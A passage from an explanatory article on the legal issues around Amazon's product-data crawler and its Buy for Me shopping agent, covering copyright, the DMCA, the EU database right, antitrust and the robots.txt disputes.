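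A more recent ruling favors website owners. In March 2026 a federal court in California held that copyright law did not override the contract claims in Reddit's lawsuit against Anthropic (Crowell & Moring, *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted*, 2026). Reddit, a discussion site, says Anthropic copied its users' posts to train AI. The case returned to state court, where Anthropic made the copyright argument again in August. *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit* (Miller, 2026) reported that the judge seemed receptive to Reddit's argument about its users' privacy but gave no sign of how he would rule. A shop might make a similar privacy argument about its customers' reviews, but probably not about its prices.

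### Who owns a price, a photo or a review?

The main American case on copying facts is about telephone directories. Feist Publications copied listings from Rural Telephone Service's directory, including four fake entries that Rural had planted, which proved the copying. The Supreme Court still ruled for Feist in 1991, holding that copyright doesn't protect facts, however much work it takes to collect them. Copyright can protect an original selection or arrangement of facts, but the court found nothing original about listing names alphabetically.

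Amazon could therefore record that the chain charges $32 for a cartridge that prints 600 pages. It would need to be more careful with the chain's own description of the cartridge. Copyright also protects most product photos, but if the manufacturer owns the photo on the chain's page, the manufacturer could sue over it and the chain probably couldn't.

Customers usually own the reviews they write. Reddit likewise doesn't own its users' posts, which is why it made no copyright claim against Anthropic. Amazon might argue that many reviews are too short for copyright, but a New York court rejected a similar argument about excerpts from Reddit posts. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that the court limited the rule against protecting short phrases to those of about one to four words. Amazon could still record that three buyers reported leaks without copying their words.

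Briefly copying a page to extract the facts may also be fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without a license. That argument would be weaker if Amazon showed the chain's photos to its own shoppers. Ropes & Gray reported in May 2026 that no appeals court had yet decided whether AI training is fair use, so there is little guidance for related kinds of copying.

### What if the shop puts up a barrier?

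The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) bans getting around technology that controls access to copyrighted work. Robots.txt probably doesn't count. A court ruled in December 2025 that it was more like a "keep off the grass" sign, according to Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* (2025).

Software that detects bots might count, but two courts reached different results in 2026. Both cases concerned SearchGuard, Google's system for blocking automated copying of its search results, and SerpApi, a company that sells data from those results. On July 20 a California judge dismissed Google's claims. PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* gives two reasons: some search results contain no copyrighted material, and Google had not shown that the owners of the rest had authorized SearchGuard.

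The New York court let most of Reddit's DMCA claims against SerpApi and Perplexity go ahead. It held that SearchGuard could control access even though people can still read the results, comparing it to a door that uses facial recognition to admit only residents. The details Reddit gave of its agreements with Google also helped show that SearchGuard had the necessary authority.

A typical product page is closer to the New York case, because it often contains photos or descriptions that the shop owns. A page with only a price and a specification table would be closer to the California one. Google asked for $200 to $2,500 for each time SerpApi got around SearchGuard. At $200 each, 10,000 pages would cost $2 million if the court counted every page separately. But both rulings came early in the cases, before either court had decided the facts.

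Amazon's promise to respect robots.txt may also have legal consequences. Reddit alleges that Anthropic publicly said it honored robots.txt but then ignored it. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) reports that copyright law didn't override Reddit's claim under California's law on unfair business practices. A shop might bring a similar claim if Amazonbot ignored its robots.txt file.

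### The European database right

The European Union gives database owners much of the protection that the American court denied to Rural. A company that invests substantially in collecting, checking or presenting data can stop others from taking a substantial part of that data.

BDK Advokati's *BoligPortal v. ReData* describes how a Danish court applied this right in October 2025. ReData had copied details such as rents and numbers of rooms from BoligPortal, a rental housing site. BoligPortal posted 12 advertisements with invented details, much as Rural had planted fake entries, and the details soon appeared on ReData's site. The court banned ReData from copying the data or making it public, but refused to order it to delete the data it already had.

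The court couldn't tell how much of the database ReData had taken, so it relied on an EU rule that even a small part can be "substantial" if it represents a large investment. It also rejected ReData's argument that BoligPortal should have blocked its crawler in robots.txt, because BoligPortal's published policy already banned scraping. A shop in Denmark may therefore be able to object to the World Product Graph without knowing the name of Amazon's crawler.

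In a 2004 case about horse racing data, the European Court of Justice held that only investment in collecting and checking existing data counts towards the database right, not investment in creating data. The table shows how the two kinds of protection apply to a shop's page.

| Data on the page | US copyright | EU database right |
|---|---|---|
| Price | None, because it is a fact | Doubtful, because the shop set the price itself |
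| Specification table | None for the facts, but perhaps for original wording or arrangement | Fairly strong if the shop paid to collect and check the facts |
| Product photo | Usually protected, though the manufacturer may own it | Possible for a large collection |
| Customer review | Usually protected, and owned by the customer | Possible for a large collection that the shop paid to gather and check |

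The right belongs to database makers based in the EU, so an American chain generally couldn't use it. The Danish ruling also doesn't bind courts in other countries, which might be less generous.

### Could Amazon use the prices against its own sellers?

In September 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, and 17 states accused Amazon of crawling the web for lower prices and penalizing sellers who charged less elsewhere. The FTC objects to the alleged penalties, not to checking rivals' prices, which shops have long done.

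Suppose a seller offers a desk lamp for $40 on Amazon and $36 on its own website, where it doesn't pay Amazon's fees. According to the FTC, Amazon may respond by removing the seller from the "Buy Box," the part of the page with the main purchase button, or ranking the lamp lower in search results. The seller can restore its sales by cutting the Amazon price to $36 or raising the price on its own site to $40. The FTC says sellers raise prices elsewhere to avoid the penalty, which leaves shoppers with no cheaper place to buy.

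Amazon replies that sellers set their own prices and that, like any shop, it doesn't want to promote a bad deal. This defense is reasonable if sellers mostly respond by cutting their Amazon prices, but much less so if they mostly raise prices elsewhere. Judge John Chun let the FTC's case proceed in 2024 and later set a trial for February 2027. New Jersey's attorney general has since filed her own antitrust suit, according to Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction*.

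The World Product Graph could make this kind of monitoring more thorough. If the lamp has a different name on the seller's website, better product matching would help Amazon find the $36 price. But Amazon could also use the match to tell shoppers that the lamp is cheaper elsewhere, which would put downward pressure on prices. No reporting on the plan shows whether Amazon would do either.

### What does the EU forbid?

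The EU's Digital Markets Act, a law for very large online platforms, has applied to Amazon's marketplace since March 2024. It bars platforms from stopping sellers from charging less on other sites. It also bars Amazon from using non-public data that sellers or their customers generate on the marketplace to compete with those sellers. For example, Amazon may not use a seller's private sales figures for a popular desk lamp to plan a lamp of its own. Amazon had promised the European Commission something similar in December 2022.

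This rule would have little effect on crawling, because a price on an open website is public. It would matter more for product feeds. If a marketplace seller sent Amazon details of a lamp three months before launch, Amazon probably could not use them to prepare a competing lamp.

Procter & Gamble's data might not get the same protection. The rule covers businesses that sell to customers through the marketplace, and a company that sells wholesale to Amazon may not count as one.

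### Is it a double standard?

Constantin reports that in September 2026 Amazon's spokesperson said apps that buy things for customers should "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate." With Buy for Me, Amazon had made that decision for many small shops. Hitchcock Paper, a Virginia stationery supplier, learned about the program when dozens of orders arrived for a stress ball it doesn't sell (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Amazon has complained that Meta likewise never told it Muse would use its store.

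Amazon's rules for live page requests are also hard to reconcile. Its robots.txt file disallows ChatGPT-User, which fetches a page only when someone asks ChatGPT a question. Amzn-User does much the same job for Alexa, yet Amazon says Amzn-User may ignore parts of other sites' robots.txt files because a customer can start the request. By that reasoning, Amazon should let ChatGPT-User fetch its pages too.

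In the passage quoted by Frankfurt Kurnit, the hiQ court warned of "information monopolies" if companies could freely decide who may collect data that they show to the public but don't own. Amazon would benefit from this principle when it crawled other sites. But if it also kept other companies' crawlers off its own public pages, it could end up with their product data as well as its own, while they had only theirs. IBTimes UK titled its article *Amazon's AI Hypocrisy*.

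Amazon's best answer is that reading a public page differs from acting inside a customer's account. A crawler sees what any visitor to a product page would see, while an agent in an account may see the customer's address and past orders, and its mistakes can cost money. The hiQ ruling makes a similar distinction between public pages and those behind a password. Amazon can also argue that it treats ordinary crawlers fairly evenly, since it uses robots.txt to turn away OpenAI's GPTBot and any shop can do the same to Amazonbot.

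This is a good defense of the World Product Graph, provided its crawler identifies itself, obeys robots.txt and stays out of password-protected pages. It is a weaker defense of Buy for Me because, as The Decoder explains, Amazon's system doesn't only read the other shop's site but also sends it encrypted payment and shipping details and completes a purchase there.

Buy for Me still differs from the agents Amazon has fought. From Amazon's description, it doesn't seem to need the customer's existing account with the other shop, so it has no reason to look at old orders. Meta also refused to take Amazon out of Muse, whereas Amazon says it promptly removes merchants who ask. However, some merchants didn't know there was anything to opt out of.

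A victory over Perplexity could also help merchants challenge Buy for Me. The appeals court ruled for Perplexity because Comet runs on the customer's computer, so the customer was the one visiting Amazon. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the court did not decide whether a developer with more control over its agent could be the visitor. Buy for Me presumably runs on Amazon's computers, so if Amazon persuades a court that Perplexity is responsible for what its agent does, merchants could use the same reasoning against Amazon.

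A hacking claim would still be difficult if any guest can use the shop's checkout. A contract claim might be easier, because some shops make buyers accept their terms before they pay. If those terms ban bots and Amazon's agent ticks the box to accept them, a court would have to decide whether Amazon agreed to them or only the customer did.

In comments published with *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the law professor Eric Goldman says courts are still unsure who is legally responsible for actions online. He mentions an older case about a cable company that stored television recordings for its customers. The court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. Amazon could make the same argument about customers who tap "Buy for Me," but that would make it harder for Amazon to blame Perplexity for what users ask Comet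 to do.

### What could rivals do in return?

A retailer could start by disallowing all three Amazon crawlers in its robots.txt file, though it would then appear less often in Alexa's answers. It could also use a service such as Cloudflare, which can block AI crawlers or charge them for access. Amazon already rewards some websites for allowing Amazonbot. Independent content creators who allow it may get an extra 1% commission on eligible sales, along with free hosting credits. A large retailer would probably want much more in exchange for allowing Amazon to crawl its site.

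Requiring customers to log in would strengthen a shop's claims under both hacking and contract law. But most shops would lose more than they gained, because search engines couldn't read their pages and some shoppers would leave.

Retailers could also copy BoligPortal's trick and list a few invented products to see whether they turn up in Alexa for Shopping. An American shop should include its own photo and description, since copying bare facts probably isn't illegal, and be ready to cancel orders in case Buy for Me sells one of the fake products.

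Finally, retailers could crawl Amazon. Under the hiQ ruling, Walmart probably wouldn't be hacking if it read Amazon's public prices, although Amazon could try to block its crawler or sue over its terms of use. Walmart could also admit Amazon's crawler only if Amazon admitted Walmart's agent, Sparky. Walmart has already written terms for agents that visit its site.

A small stationery shop has no such bargaining power. It can email Amazon to opt out and then, like Angie Chua, check whether Amazon has removed the listings.
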